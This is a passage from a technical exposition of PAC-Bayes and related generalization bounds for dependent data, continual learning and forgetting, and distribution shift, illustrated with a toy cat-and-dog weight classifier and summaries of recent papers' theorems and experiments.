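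R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + 2λ(1 + 1/(nγ))/(n − 10λ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(λγ).

(This λ is on the original scale, where it multiplies an average.)

Suppose small and large animals are equally common, and each arrival has a 95% chance of being in the same size group as the one before. An animal's weight depends on the past only through its group. Runs then last 20 animals on average, and γ is 0.19. With 10,000 records, a KL divergence of 5 and δ = 0.05, the bound with the best λ adds 0.23 to the empirical risk. If runs last 100 animals on average, γ is 0.04 and the bound adds 0.60. With independent arrivals, it still adds 0.09, whereas Catoni's i.i.d. form adds only 0.02, so part of the addition comes from looser constants in the proof.

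Earlier bounds for dependent data contained unknown constants such as γ, and researchers assumed a limit on them. Karagulyan and Alquier point out that if someone assumes γ is at least 0.1, the bound is wrong when the true value is 0.05 and needlessly loose when it is 0.9. For a chain with a finite number of states, they instead estimate γ from the data. The learner counts how often each state follows each other state, computes the gap of the resulting transition table, and enlarges the bound slightly to allow for error in the estimate. In their simulations, this bound was essentially as tight as the one that uses the true γ.

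The estimate is less reliable when some states are rare, because the sample contains few transitions from them. The theorem also assumes that the sample is long enough relative to the true gap. With infinitely many states, the estimate requires strong assumptions about the chain, such as a known type of equation for how each value depends on the last. No amount of data from a chain can confirm that its transition probabilities will stay the same.

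### Cumulative loss over a sequence of tasks

In the usual continual learning setting, the distribution changes from task to task but stays fixed within each task. This setting lies between a stable process and a stream in which every example may come from a new distribution. *PAC-Bayes bounds for cumulative loss in Continual Learning* (Friedman and Meir, 2026) extends the online theorem to this case. Friedman and Meir consider the online version pessimistic because it allows every example to be adversarial.

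Their learner meets T tasks in sequence. Each task has its own unknown distribution and supplies m i.i.d. examples. The tasks may be related in any way or not at all, and the learner can't go back to all the old data. The posterior Qᵢ from training on task i becomes the prior for task i + 1. The cumulative loss is the sum of the risks Rᵢ(Qᵢ), each measured on task i just after training on it. It therefore measures how well the learner takes in new tasks (plasticity), but not how later training affects old ones, which Friedman and Meir (2026) treat separately in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*.

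With rᵢ for the empirical risk on the examples of task i, and Q₀ for the original prior, the general bound has the form

(1/T) Σ Rᵢ(Qᵢ) ≤ (1/T) Σ [ rᵢ(Qᵢ) + KL(Qᵢ‖Qᵢ₋₁)/λ ] + C(λ, m, T).

The learner can compute each task's term from that task's data alone, add it to a running total, and then discard the data. The bound therefore gives a guarantee even for a learner with very little memory. Pentina and Lampert's bound for future tasks, by contrast, required retraining on all the old tasks.

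The last term, C, does not depend on what the learner does. Replacing each single example in the martingale argument with a batch of m gives

C = λ/(8m) + ln(1/δ)/(λT)

for losses between 0 and 1. If the KL divergence averages 20 per task and each task has 1,000 examples, the best λ adds 0.10 to the average training loss. This figure is the same for 120 tasks as for 12,000, because only the confidence term shrinks with T. The bounds for future tasks had a similar part that more tasks could not reduce.

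For the KL term to shrink as tasks accumulate, λ has to grow with T. Setting λ = √T divides the average KL divergence by √T, but it also turns λ/(8m) into √T/(8m), which grows unless m, the number of examples per task, grows at least as fast as √T. This explains why the paper's main theorem assumes that m is much larger than √T, according to Papernotes' online summary, *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Cumulative Loss in Continual Learning*. The summary's rule of thumb is that each task should have more examples than the square root of the number of tasks. For a model retrained every day for a year, √365 is about 19, so a few dozen examples per day would be enough.

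That rule depends on small updates. With 36 examples per day and an average divergence of 1 per update, the formula with λ = √T adds 0.12 to the training loss, so the bound can still certify a model that barely changes. If the model has to learn something substantially new each day and the average divergence is 20, the formula adds more than 1 and the bound is vacuous.

### What the loss depends on in the long run

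Friedman and Meir also prove an oracle bound for learners that use Gibbs posteriors. Let h*₁:ᵢ₋₁ be the hypothesis with the lowest total risk on all tasks before task i, and h*ᵢ₋₁ the best one for the previous task alone. As both m and T go to infinity, the average cumulative loss is at most the long-run average of

min( risk of h*₁:ᵢ₋₁ on task i, risk of h*ᵢ₋₁ on task i ).

So, on average, the learner does at least as well on each new task as the better of two predictors it could have had before the task began. Computing this bound requires knowing the distributions, but the bound shows how the order of tasks matters. For the technical assumptions, Papernotes lists a bounded set of hypotheses and a total risk that varies smoothly and has a single lowest point.

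Suppose the best threshold is 4 kg in one town and 8 kg in another, and a travelling clinic spends a year in each. The best threshold for the previous task is right on every task except the first one after the move. If the clinic alternates between the towns every week, the previous week's threshold is always wrong, and the best single threshold for both towns is a compromise. The oracle bound is therefore higher for alternating tasks. With a richer set of hypotheses, such as one that also uses ear shape, a single predictor could suit both towns and the order would hardly matter. In experiments with linear regression, a single switch between two kinds of task produced a much lower cumulative loss than alternation, and the effect almost disappeared in models with many more parameters than they needed. If the tasks drift slowly, the bound rises in proportion to the largest change between consecutive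 tasks.

The bound can be very loose when tasks are unrelated. With unlimited examples per task, a learner could ignore its past and learn each task from scratch, while the best earlier predictor might be useless. Papernotes lists the related limitation that cumulative loss often matters less than average loss over all tasks when the learner has plenty of data for each.

### The vision experiments

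Friedman and Meir computed the general bound for small convolutional networks on series of 120 image tasks. In permuted MNIST, each task scrambles the pixels of the digits differently, and in the "split" series each task contains only some of the classes. They compared elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, with variational inference (VI), which trains a distribution over weights and minimises the right-hand side of the bound directly. The table shows the average error just after each task and the bound on that error, as reported by Papernotes.

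| Series | Method | Observed error | Bound | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | EWC | 1.0% | 10.6% | 9.6 |
| Permuted MNIST | VI | 15.5% | 17.9% | 2.4 |
| Split MNIST | EWC | 0.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 |
| Split MNIST | VI | 17.6% | 19.4% | 1.8 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | EWC | 34.4% | 47.9% | 13.5 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | VI | 49.8% | 52.2% | 2.4 |

All the bounds except the last are non-vacuous. VI trains on the bound, which keeps it close to the observed error, but VI's error is so much higher than EWC's that EWC still has the lower guaranteed error in every series. Single-task learning showed the same trade-off. The bounds also improve over the series. For EWC on permuted MNIST, the bound fell to 5.1% by task 120, because each posterior is a better starting point for the next task than the original prior was.

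On a harder series made from ImageNet, where random guessing would be wrong about 98% of the time, EWC had an average error of 33.5% and a bound of 40.1%. A method that replays stored examples from old tasks had an error of 55.7% and a bound of 62.5%. Replay would therefore rank last by cumulative loss alone, even though it had the least forgetting, 2.8 points compared with 5.7 for EWC.

Testing on held-out data is again a strong alternative to a PAC-Bayes bound. If the learner sets aside 10 examples from each of 120 tasks and tests the finished posterior on them, the martingale argument applies to these 1,200 test losses with no KL term. At δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.035, and it falls to 0.011 with 100 held-out examples per task. As with a single task, the PAC-Bayes bound is more useful when labels are scarce, but the KL term must then also be small.

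### From the past average to the next prediction

Suppose the shelter has recorded an average loss of 0.03 over 10,000 animals, with each loss measured before the update. With 95% confidence, its average conditional risk over those steps was at most 0.042. Overnight a breeder of toy dogs goes out of business, and animal 10,001 is certain to be a 3 kg dog. The posterior gives weight only to thresholds above 3 kg, so the Gibbs predictor is certain to call the animal a cat, and the risk at this step is 1.

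The certificate for the first 10,000 steps is still true. The average over all 10,001 steps also looks fine, since a single failure raises it only from 0.0300 to 0.0301. If the learner got every later animal wrong, the average would reach 10% only after 778 of them. Starting a new record after every 1,000 animals would reveal the problem sooner but widen the margin to 0.039. The shelter would still discover the problem only after the errors had happened.

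A better proof could not close this gap. For any learner and any stream, we can keep the first 10,000 steps and replace the next example with one whose label has the lower probability under the current posterior. With two classes, the Gibbs predictor's risk at that step is then at least one half, and it is 1 if all the hypotheses agree. The original and altered streams produce the same records up to step 10,000, so no calculation from those records can distinguish them. Likewise, an average error of 1% over 120 tasks does not limit the error on task 121.

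A guarantee for the next step needs an assumption that connects it to the earlier ones. If the animals are i.i.d., the shelter can pick one of its 10,000 saved posteriors at random and use it from then on. The expected loss on a new animal is then exactly the average that the certificate bounds by 0.042. For a Markov chain, stationarity provides the connection. For a drifting stream, a known limit on how far the next distribution can be from the earlier ones could provide it, but the shelter would have to get that limit from somewhere other than its records.

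## Bounds on forgetting

A bound on cumulative loss covers the error on each task just after the learner has trained on it, but doesn't limit the error on that task later. Suppose a travelling clinic uses a predictor that tells cats from dogs by weight. The clinic spends a year in a town where the best threshold is 6 kg, then a year in a town where it is 5 kg. Its predictor now suits the second town, but owners from the first still bring in their animals, so the clinic needs a bound on its current error for the first town.

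### Measuring forgetting

Let Rᵢ be the risk on task i and Qᵢ the posterior just after training on it. After T tasks, the forgetting on task i is Rᵢ(Q_T) − Rᵢ(Qᵢ).

Experimenters estimate forgetting by training on the tasks in order and measuring the predictor's test accuracy on every task after each stage. *FreeMOCA* (2026) defines backward transfer in the usual way, as the current accuracy on an old task minus the accuracy just after learning it. If the accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, the backward transfer is −15 points and the forgetting is 15 points. Friedman and Meir instead use "backward transfer" for the loss on the old task after later training, which is called the old-task loss here.

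### A bound from the change of measure

Let Q be the posterior before the learner trains on the latest task and Q′ the posterior afterwards. R_old is the risk on some earlier task, and r_new is the empirical risk on the latest one. In the change-of-measure inequality, take Q as the prior, Q′ as the posterior and φ(h) = λ(R_old(h) − r_new(h)). Dividing by λ and rearranging gives the bound of Friedman and Meir:

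R_old(Q′) ≤ r_new(Q′) + KL(Q′‖Q)/λ + D, with D = (1/λ) ln E_Q[e^(λ(R_old(h) − r_new(h)))].

The first term is the new predictor's average loss on the new training data, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the posterior the learner had before the new task. The disagreement term D compares the losses on the two tasks, hypothesis by hypothesis, under that earlier posterior. D is zero if every hypothesis has the same loss on both tasks. It can be large if some hypotheses have low loss on the new data and high loss on the old task, because the exponential gives them extra weight.

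The next step in Catoni's proof uses the i.i.d. assumption to show that the exponential average is small. Here the two losses belong to different tasks, so that step doesn't apply and the exponential average stays in the bound. But the inequality needs no assumption about how the tasks are related, and it holds with certainty for every positive λ, so λ can depend on the data.

Suppose the clinic's old posterior gives the 5 kg threshold probability 0.1 and the 6 kg threshold probability 0.9. After a year in the second town, these probabilities are reversed.

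| Threshold | Risk in the first town | Loss on the second town's records | Old posterior | New posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 6 kg | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The risk in the first town has risen from 0.046 to 0.094, so the forgetting is 0.048. The new posterior's average loss on the second town's records is 0.060, and its KL divergence from the old one is 1.76. With λ = 50, the KL term is 0.035 and D is 0.004, so the bound is 0.099. With λ = 10, the KL term is 0.176 and D is −0.077, and the bound is looser, at 0.159.

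Only the first two terms depend on the new posterior, so a learner that minimises the bound can ignore D. It minimises its loss on the new data plus a penalty for moving the posterior. This objective is the same whether the old task agrees with the new one or contradicts it, although the loss on the old task can be very different.

### When a Gibbs posterior forgets

The posterior that minimises the bound is the Gibbs posterior computed from Q and the new data. Its forgetting, measured from just before the new task, has an exact formula:

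R_old(Q′) − R_old(Q) = Cov_Q(R_old, e^(−λr_new)) / E_Q[e^(−λr_new)].

If the hypotheses that do well on the new data tend to have a high risk on the old task, the covariance is positive and the learner forgets. If the same hypotheses do well on both tasks, the covariance is negative and the new data improve performance on the old task. Friedman and Meir's oracle results for Gibbs posteriors therefore require the losses on different tasks to be positively correlated across hypotheses. The clinic's two towns do not meet this condition, because each threshold is better in one town and worse in the other.

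Positive correlation also limits the cost of serving two tasks with one posterior. Let P be the original prior and r₁ and r₂ the empirical risks on the two tasks. If e^(−λr₁) and e^(−λr₂) are positively correlated under P, the average of their product is at least the product of their averages. Taking logarithms gives, for the Gibbs posterior Q₁₂ trained on both tasks in turn,

r₁(Q₁₂) + r₂(Q₁₂) + KL(Q₁₂‖P)/λ ≤ C₁ + C₂,

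where Cᵢ is the lowest value of rᵢ(ρ) + KL(ρ‖P)/λ that any posterior ρ could reach on task i alone. By this measure, one shared posterior costs no more than two separate ones.

With a fixed λ, a Gibbs learner reaches the same final posterior in any task order, so any forgetting comes from the compromise between tasks. A Gaussian approximation may also drop hypotheses that suited earlier tasks, and this additional forgetting depends on the order.

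*Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) reaches a similar condition without posteriors. It bounds forgetting for gradient-based training through algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained model changes when one training example changes. The bound is lower when the gradients of earlier and later tasks point in similar directions, so a step that helps the new task also tends to help the old ones. Smaller initial learning rates can also reduce the bound.

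### How tight the bound can be

In a 2024 preprint, Friedman and Meir said that their upper bounds hold for any model and algorithm. In the abstract of the published version, they limit the data-dependent bounds to exemplar-free methods, which keep no examples from old tasks.

Friedman and Meir (Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents, 2025) also tested the approach on several continual learning problems and algorithms, and describe the resulting bounds as "tight and practical".

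A simplified calculation shows how the bound can stay tight when the correct rule changes abruptly, here because the line separating two classes turns by 90 degrees. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a linear rule that fits the old labels perfectly gets only half of the new labels right. Suppose that hypotheses following the old rule have a risk of 0.03 on the old task and a loss of 0.50 on the new one, and that these values are swapped for hypotheses following the new rule. Suppose also that the old posterior puts a probability of only e^(−20), about two in a billion, on hypotheses that follow the new rule. If training moves all the probability to those hypotheses, the KL divergence is 20. With λ = 100, the three terms of the bound are 0.03, 0.20 and 0.27, and their sum of 0.50 is exactly the old-task risk after the switch.

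### Can the learner compute it?

The learner can calculate its loss on the new task and the KL divergence, but D contains the risk on the old task. Friedman and Meir evaluate D with held-out data from the old tasks, so calculating the bound requires old examples even if the training method is exemplar-free.

Anyone who has such data can test the new predictor on them. With 1,000 held-out examples from an old task and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.039. To cover every old task after every stage of an 80-task series, the clinic would need 3,160 limits to hold at once, which raises the margin to 0.074. If the clinic kept an old task's training data instead, the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound would also apply to the new posterior, because it holds for all posteriors. Its KL divergence would then compare the new posterior with a prior fixed before the clinic saw those data.

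D is also harder to estimate than the old-task loss. For a neural network it has no simple formula, so the obvious method is to draw networks from the old posterior and average the exponentials. In the switch example, a sample of a few thousand networks would almost certainly contain none that follow the new rule, so the estimate of D would be −0.47 instead of 0.27, and the supposed upper bound on the old-task risk would be −0.24. A direct test of the new predictor would give a risk of about 0.50.

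For a Gibbs posterior, the circularity is exact. Substituting its formula into the bound reduces the whole right-hand side to

(1/λ) ln E_Q′[e^(λR_old(h))].

This is never less than the average of R_old under Q′, the quantity to be bounded. To compute this upper bound, the learner would need the old-task risks of the hypotheses in its new posterior, and with those, it could compute the average directly.

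The bound is still useful as an explanation and as a training objective. It could also become a certificate if someone justified an upper limit on D in advance, for example from knowledge of how the tasks arise. That limit would then replace the fixed distribution as the assumption.

Other types of bound depend on the old task too. *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer* (2026) bounds a single predictor's error on an old task by the sum of its error on the new task, a distance between the two input distributions, and the average disagreement between the two tasks' labels on the same input. There is no KL term, but the other two comparisons still require knowledge of the old task. (Theories of domain adaptation use similar disagreement terms.)

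A learner that has deleted all its old data does have one certificate. For losses between 0 and 1, the average loss under two posteriors can't differ by more than the total variation distance between them, so Pinsker's inequality gives

R_old(Q′) − R_old(Q) ≤ √(KL(Q′‖Q)/2).

If the clinic certified a risk of at most 0.05 before it deleted the records, and the next update has a KL divergence of 0.02, the risk after the update is at most 0.15. The limits for successive updates can be added together, so the clinic doesn't have to store its old posteriors. But the updates must be tiny, because at a divergence of 2 the limit on forgetting is already 1. The small update in an earlier example had a divergence of 20. An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound divides the KL divergence by the number of examples, but here no old examples remain, so the divergence isn't divided by anything.

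### A certificate for every old task

*Sample Compression for Self-Certified Continual Learning* (Comeau, Bazinet and colleagues, 2025) uses sample compression instead of PAC-Bayes to compute bounds for all past tasks at once. If a predictor depends on only a few of its training examples, the rest can serve almost as a test set. The bound includes a penalty for the freedom to choose which examples to use, much as a PAC-Bayes bound includes one for the choice of posterior.

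CoP2L builds on Pick-to-Learn. It finds the training example with the highest loss, adds it to a small "compression set", updates the network on that set, and repeats. It keeps the resulting network with the lowest bound for the current task. A replay buffer stores randomly chosen examples from old tasks that training has not used, and the algorithm can add these to the compression set later if the network starts to get them wrong.

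For an old task with n training examples, let a be the number of examples the algorithm picked while the task was new and b the number it picked from the buffer later. The bound has the binary-KL form, with the error measured on the other n − a − b examples. The complexity term is the logarithm of the number of ways to choose the two sets, plus smaller terms for the number of training steps and for when the algorithm used each buffer example. Suppose n is 10,000, a is 200 and b is 50, and there are five tasks with 200 training steps each. At δ = 0.05, the complexity term is about 1,440. If the predictor errs on 1% of the remaining 9,750 examples, its risk on the old task is at most about 17%.

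The bounds in the experiments were non-vacuous and followed the trends in test error. They were tighter for CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, than for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes of about 500 images each. They were also tighter when the learner knew which task each image came from, because there was much less to forget. The table gives test accuracy, then average forgetting, for a vision transformer, a type of image network. "Fine-tuning" means training on each task in turn without stored data.

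| Series | Scenario | Fine-tuning | Ordinary replay | CoP2L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | Class-incremental | 27.6%, 89.7 | 94.0%, 6.1 | 94.5%, 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | Task-incremental | 99.2%, 0.2 | 99.3%, 0.0 | 99.0%, 0.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 40 tasks | Class-incremental | 2.8%, 95.4 | 47.5%, 48.4 | 51.6%, 36.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 40 tasks | Task-incremental | 93.6%, 2.6 | 95.7%, 0.5 | 93.8%, 1.5 |

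Calculating the bound also requires more storage than training the network does. A buffer of 2,000 examples was enough for training, but the bound uses the loss on each old task's remaining training data. Calculating it after each new task therefore requires keeping those data, or at least a separate sample.

### How much a learner has to remember

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, ask how much memory a learner needs to avoid forgetting, whether or not it can prove that it has not forgotten. Their learner is given k tasks in sequence, each only once. It can draw unlimited examples from the current task but can carry only a limited number of bits to the next. At the end, with probability at least 0.99, it must have an error of at most ε on every task. They assume that one hypothesis in a known class fits all the tasks perfectly, so the tasks do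 not conflict.

Even so, they prove that some classes require memory proportional to at least

k × d × b / ε,

where b is the number of bits needed to store one input and d is half the VC dimension of the class. Storing a single hypothesis takes only about db bits. The lower bound also applies to "improper" learners, which may return a predictor from outside the class, as neural networks generally do.

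A simplified version of the proof resembles checking tickets. There are k venues with d gates each, and each gate has one valid ticket number out of kd possibilities. In each of the first k tasks, the learner sees the valid numbers for one venue, so the rule "accept everything" makes no errors on these tasks. The last task returns to one of these venues, and the learner sees a long list of invalid numbers for each gate. To reject these and still accept the valid ones, the learner must either have remembered the valid numbers or memorise the list of invalid ones. It didn't know which venue would come up, so the first option requires remembering the valid numbers for all of them. The second option takes just as much memory.

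The theorem's memory requirement applies to the hardest classes, and many others need far less memory. If one weight threshold separates cats from dogs in every town, the clinic only has to remember the heaviest cat and the lightest dog it has seen, however many towns it visits. The required memory also includes the predictor itself, so a large network with spare capacity may meet the requirement without storing more and more examples.

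Another exception is a learner that can go through the whole sequence several times. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that makes c passes and needs memory of about (k/ε)^(2/c) × db, apart from slower-growing factors. For 100 tasks and an error of 1%, k/ε is 10,000, and with eight passes (k/ε)^(2/c) is only 10. The algorithm trains several predictors, gives more weight to the examples they get wrong, and combines their answers. The combined predictor is improper, meaning that it need not belong to the hypothesis class. This is essential, because for some classes a learner that must return a hypothesis from the class needs memory of about kdb/(c³ε), which falls much more slowly as the number of passes increases.

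This result led Chen and colleagues to suggest that replay may be the most promising approach to continual learning. But replaying a few stored examples differs from revisiting the old tasks. *Replay can provably increase forgetting* (2025) constructs tasks for linear models in which replaying randomly selected old examples increases expected forgetting, and finds similar behaviour in neural networks. The effect depends on which examples the learner replays and how the tasks are related.

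### PAC-Bayes as a motivation for regularisers

Papers on continual learning also cite PAC-Bayes bounds to justify adding a penalty to the training loss. Such a penalty can work well even if the theorem behind it guarantees very little. *Dynamic Feedback Engines* (Wu, Wang and Huang, 2025) proposes GRACE, which attaches a classifier to each layer of a network and measures the entropy of each classifier's output, which is low when the classifier is confident. A penalty during training is meant to stop any layer from becoming much more or less confident than the others.

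Their PAC-Bayes theorem limits the risk on the current task plus λΔ, where Δ is the squared distance of the layers' entropies from target values. Write R for the risk, r for the empirical risk, Δ̂ for the value of Δ on the training data and K for the usual square-root term, with everything averaged over the posterior. The theorem then reads

R + λΔ ≤ r + λΔ̂ + K + λΔ.

The term λΔ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves R ≤ r + λΔ̂ + K. The ordinary McAllester bound is essentially R ≤ r + K. Since Δ̂ can't be negative, the entropy terms only loosen the bound. The penalty might still help indirectly, by leading training to a posterior with a smaller K or r, but the theorem doesn't show this.

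The experiments are better evidence for the method. On ten tasks made from CIFAR-100, with a buffer of 1,000 images, GRACE reached an average accuracy of 39.4%, compared with 37.4% for the best existing method. Without the entropy scaling, it reached 37.2%. The results include accuracy and forgetting but no value for the bound.

Wu and colleagues also prove a separate bound on forgetting that does not use PAC-Bayes. It adds up how far each later task can move the weights and multiplies the total by the steepest slope of the old task's loss along the way. To limit the movement, they assume that each new training objective is strongly convex, or bowl-shaped, between the network's old and new weights, which is generally not true for deep networks. The bound also depends on the steepness of each bowl, and the learner doesn't know the slope of the old task's loss once the old data are gone.

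## Carrying a bound over to a changed distribution

Forgetting arises when the predictor changes while the old task's distribution stays the same. A fixed predictor can also face a changed distribution. Suppose a shelter has certified its predictor on its own records and wants to use it at a new branch in another town. It has the weights of the animals there, but no vet has recorded their species yet.

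The labelled data come from the source distribution, P, and the data met in use come from the target distribution, P′. R(ρ) and R′(ρ) are the risks of the same posterior ρ under P and P′. An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound limits R(ρ), so a guarantee for the new town also needs a limit on the difference R′(ρ) − R(ρ).

### Change of measure between data distributions

The change-of-measure inequality compares averages under any two distributions, so it works for examples as well as for hypotheses. Let ℓ(z) be the posterior's average loss on example z, between 0 and 1. Take P as the "prior", P′ as the "posterior" and φ(z) = s(ℓ(z) − R(ρ)), where s is any positive number. The average of φ under P′ is s(R′(ρ) − R(ρ)), so

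s(R′(ρ) − R(ρ)) ≤ KL(P′‖P) + ln E_P[e^(s(ℓ(z) − R(ρ)))].

Under P, the exponent has mean zero and lies in an interval of length s. Hoeffding's lemma therefore limits the last term to s²/8, and dividing by s gives

R′(ρ) ≤ R(ρ) + KL(P′‖P)/s + s/8.

The best choice is s = √(8 KL(P′‖P)), which makes the bound

R′(ρ) ≤ R(ρ) + √(KL(P′‖P)/2).

The limit on forgetting after a small update had the same form, with two posteriors in place of the two data distributions.

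The earlier predictor mislabels every toy dog, so its risk rises from 0.154 to 0.436 when toy dogs go from 10% to 40% of arrivals. If nothing else changes, KL(P′‖P) is 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln(2/3), or about 0.31, and the bound on the new risk is 0.548. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.30, and adding it to the old risk instead gives a tighter bound of 0.454.

As with forgetting, more records don't help, and the KL version is vacuous once the divergence reaches 2. Divergences of independent features add up, so a divergence of 0.02 in each of 100 such features is enough. The divergence is infinite if the target gives any probability to something the source never produces, such as an unknown class or an animal heavier than any the old town could send. Total variation stays finite in these cases, but the whole probability of the new part counts as possible error.

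The divergence also splits into two parts. One compares the input distributions, and the learner can in principle estimate it from unlabelled data. The other compares the label distributions at each input, averaged over the target inputs, and estimating it requires target labels.

### Counting only the changes that affect the predictors

A divergence between distributions counts every difference, including those that make no difference to any available predictor. In 2013, Pascal Germain and colleagues published a PAC-Bayes bound for two-class problems that avoids this. Draw two hypotheses independently from ρ. Let d(ρ) be the probability that they disagree on a new input, and e(ρ) the probability that both are wrong. With two classes, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so the expected number of wrong answers is d(ρ) + 2e(ρ). It is also 2R(ρ), and therefore

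R(ρ) = d(ρ)/2 + e(ρ).

The same identity holds for the target. Subtracting one from the other gives

R′(ρ) ≤ R(ρ) + ½|d′(ρ) − d(ρ)| + |e′(ρ) − e(ρ)|.

Combining this with a PAC-Bayes bound on R(ρ) gives the 2013 theorem. The disagreement term needs no labels because it only compares predictions with each other, but the joint-error term needs target labels. Estimating the disagreement from samples adds complexity terms, in which the KL divergence is doubled because disagreement is measured between two predictors drawn from ρ.

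Suppose the posterior gives the 5 kg threshold probability 0.1 and the 6 kg threshold 0.9. Two thresholds drawn from it differ with probability 0.18, and they disagree only about animals between 5 and 6 kg. If such animals rise from 10% to 40% of arrivals, the disagreement rises from 0.018 to 0.072, and half of that increase, 0.027, is added to the bound. The same change would add 0.394 to the KL bound. But if the new arrivals are toy dogs weighing 3 kg, both thresholds classify them as cats, so the disagreement hardly changes and almost all of the increase in risk appears in the joint-error term.

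In 2016, Germain and colleagues proved a second bound, which keeps the target disagreement and replaces the difference in joint errors with a factor. For any q above 1,

R′(ρ) ≤ d′(ρ)/2 + β_q × e(ρ)^(1 − 1/q) + η, with β_q = ( E_P[(P′(z)/P(z))^q] )^(1/q).

It follows from writing the target's joint error as a source average, with each example weighted by P′(z)/P(z), and applying Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product. As q grows, β_q approaches the largest ratio between the two distributions and the exponent approaches 1. The last term, η, covers target examples outside the source's support and equals their probability times the highest risk any hypothesis has on them.

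For the toy dogs, whose share rises from 10% to 40%, the largest ratio is 4. If the hypotheses hardly ever disagree, the source joint error is about 0.154 and the bound is 0.616, or 0.555 with q = 2. Neither improves on the KL bound. But if the source joint error were only 0.01, the bound would be 0.04, whereas the KL bound would still add 0.394. The 2016 bound therefore suits predictors that are very accurate on the source. β_q does not depend on the posterior, but it compares the source and target distributions over input-label pairs. Without target labels, the learner can estimate β_q only by assuming that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. For η, the learner must either assume the worst case or know something about the labels in the region that η covers.

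*Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Ma and Michailidis, 2026) adapts the 2013 bound to forecasting and replaces the i.i.d. assumption for the source data with a martingale argument. A small randomised layer corrects the output of a large, fixed forecasting network. At each step, the method adds up the loss on stored source examples, a complexity term and half the change in disagreement. Disagreement is the squared distance between forecasts drawn from the posterior, scaled and capped at 1.

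Huang and colleagues leave out the joint-error term because the outcomes arrive only after the forecast. Without that term, the total is not an upper bound on the target risk, and they do not present it as a bound on forecasting error. They calculate the complete certificate, for a capped loss, only once the outcomes are known. They use the incomplete total as a warning signal and a training penalty. For a model trained on Miami weather and used in New York, this total rose in seasons when the two climates differed more.

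The corrective layer did improve the forecasts. A convolutional network trained on data from one electricity transformer had a mean absolute error of 0.46 on that transformer and 2.51 on a second. Adding the layer, and updating it as outcomes arrived, reduced the error on the second to 0.53. Training without the certificate in the objective still reduced it to 0.63, so most of the improvement came from learning from the new outcomes.

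### Reweighting the old data

Another approach adjusts the source data before computing the bound. It assumes covariate shift, which means that the inputs have changed but the relation between inputs and labels has not. Let w(x) = P′(x)/P(x) be the density ratio, the factor by which inputs like x are more common in the target. Then

R′(h) = E_P[w(x) × loss of h on (x, y)],

so a weighted average over the old records estimates the risk in the new town. Suppose animals under 4 kg rise from 20% to 60% of arrivals, and a rule errs on 20% of them and 5% of the others. Each old record of a light animal gets a weight of 3, and each of the others a weight of 0.5. The unweighted risk is 0.08. The weighted risk is 0.14, which is exactly the rule's risk in the new town.

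Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, train a neural network to estimate the ratio from unlabelled inputs. They then apply a bound of McAllester's type to the weighted loss. Write ŵ for the estimated ratio and r_ŵ(ρ) for the weighted empirical risk on t source examples that did not help to train ŵ. If the weighted loss stays between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors,

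R′(ρ) ≤ r_ŵ(ρ) + B + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ln t + 2) / (2t − 1) ).

B is the error caused by using ŵ instead of w. For losses between 0 and 1, it is at most the average of |w(x) − ŵ(x)| over the source.

Large weights loosen the bound. With weights of up to 3, the learner has to divide the loss by 3 before applying the theorem and multiply the result by 3 afterwards. For 10,000 records, a KL divergence of 5 and δ = 0.05, this raises the margin from 0.031 to 0.093. Uneven weights also make the estimate noisier, because a few records dominate the average. In this example, the 10,000 weighted records give an estimate about as precise as 5,000 unweighted ones would. For two normal distributions with equal spread and means μ standard deviations apart, the effective sample size is a fraction e^(−μ²) of the actual one, which is 78% for half a standard deviation and 1.8% for two. A shift of half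 a standard deviation in each of 20 independent features leaves 0.7%.

The learner can't compute B because it doesn't know the true ratio. Enabe and Provasi constrain their network so that the weights average 1 and reproduce the target averages of selected features. In a test on normal distributions with a known ratio, an unconstrained network came close to all these averages but still had a root-mean-square error of 0.127. The constraints reduced the error to 0.080, still above the goal of 0.05. Matching the averages therefore doesn't prove that the ratio is accurate.

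A second version of the theorem holds simultaneously for every sample size above a chosen minimum, so the learner can stop at any point past that minimum. Enabe and Provasi describe the resulting increase in the margin as growing like √(log log t), but the terms their theorem adds under the square root grow like log t. For 10,000 unweighted records and a minimum of 100, these terms raise the margin from 0.031 to 0.041. As a next step, Enabe and Provasi suggest the supermartingale method of Chugg and colleagues, which would give the same protection with a smaller increase.

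They tested the method on six real shifts, with ten runs each and δ = 0.05. One used a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing data, with the first 18 months as the source and months 25 to 33 as the target. The other five used US census data to predict income in one state from another. The median bound on the error rate was 0.298, which is far from vacuous, but the bounds often failed to hold.

| Shift | Change in the share of positive labels | Runs in which the bound held |
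|---|---|---|
| New York to Vermont, Texas to Wyoming, California to New York | None | 100% |
| Florida to Alaska | 6 points | 40% |
| California to South Dakota | 14 points | 30% |
| Bank, early to late months | 42 points | 0% |

Enabe and Provasi conclude that the bound fails when the covariate-shift assumption does not hold. The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the share of positive labels can also change under pure covariate shift. For example, if a shelter starts receiving more heavy animals, it will also receive more dogs. The reported bounds also leave out B and use weights capped at 5, and either choice could make them too low.

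### Preparing for the worst nearby distribution

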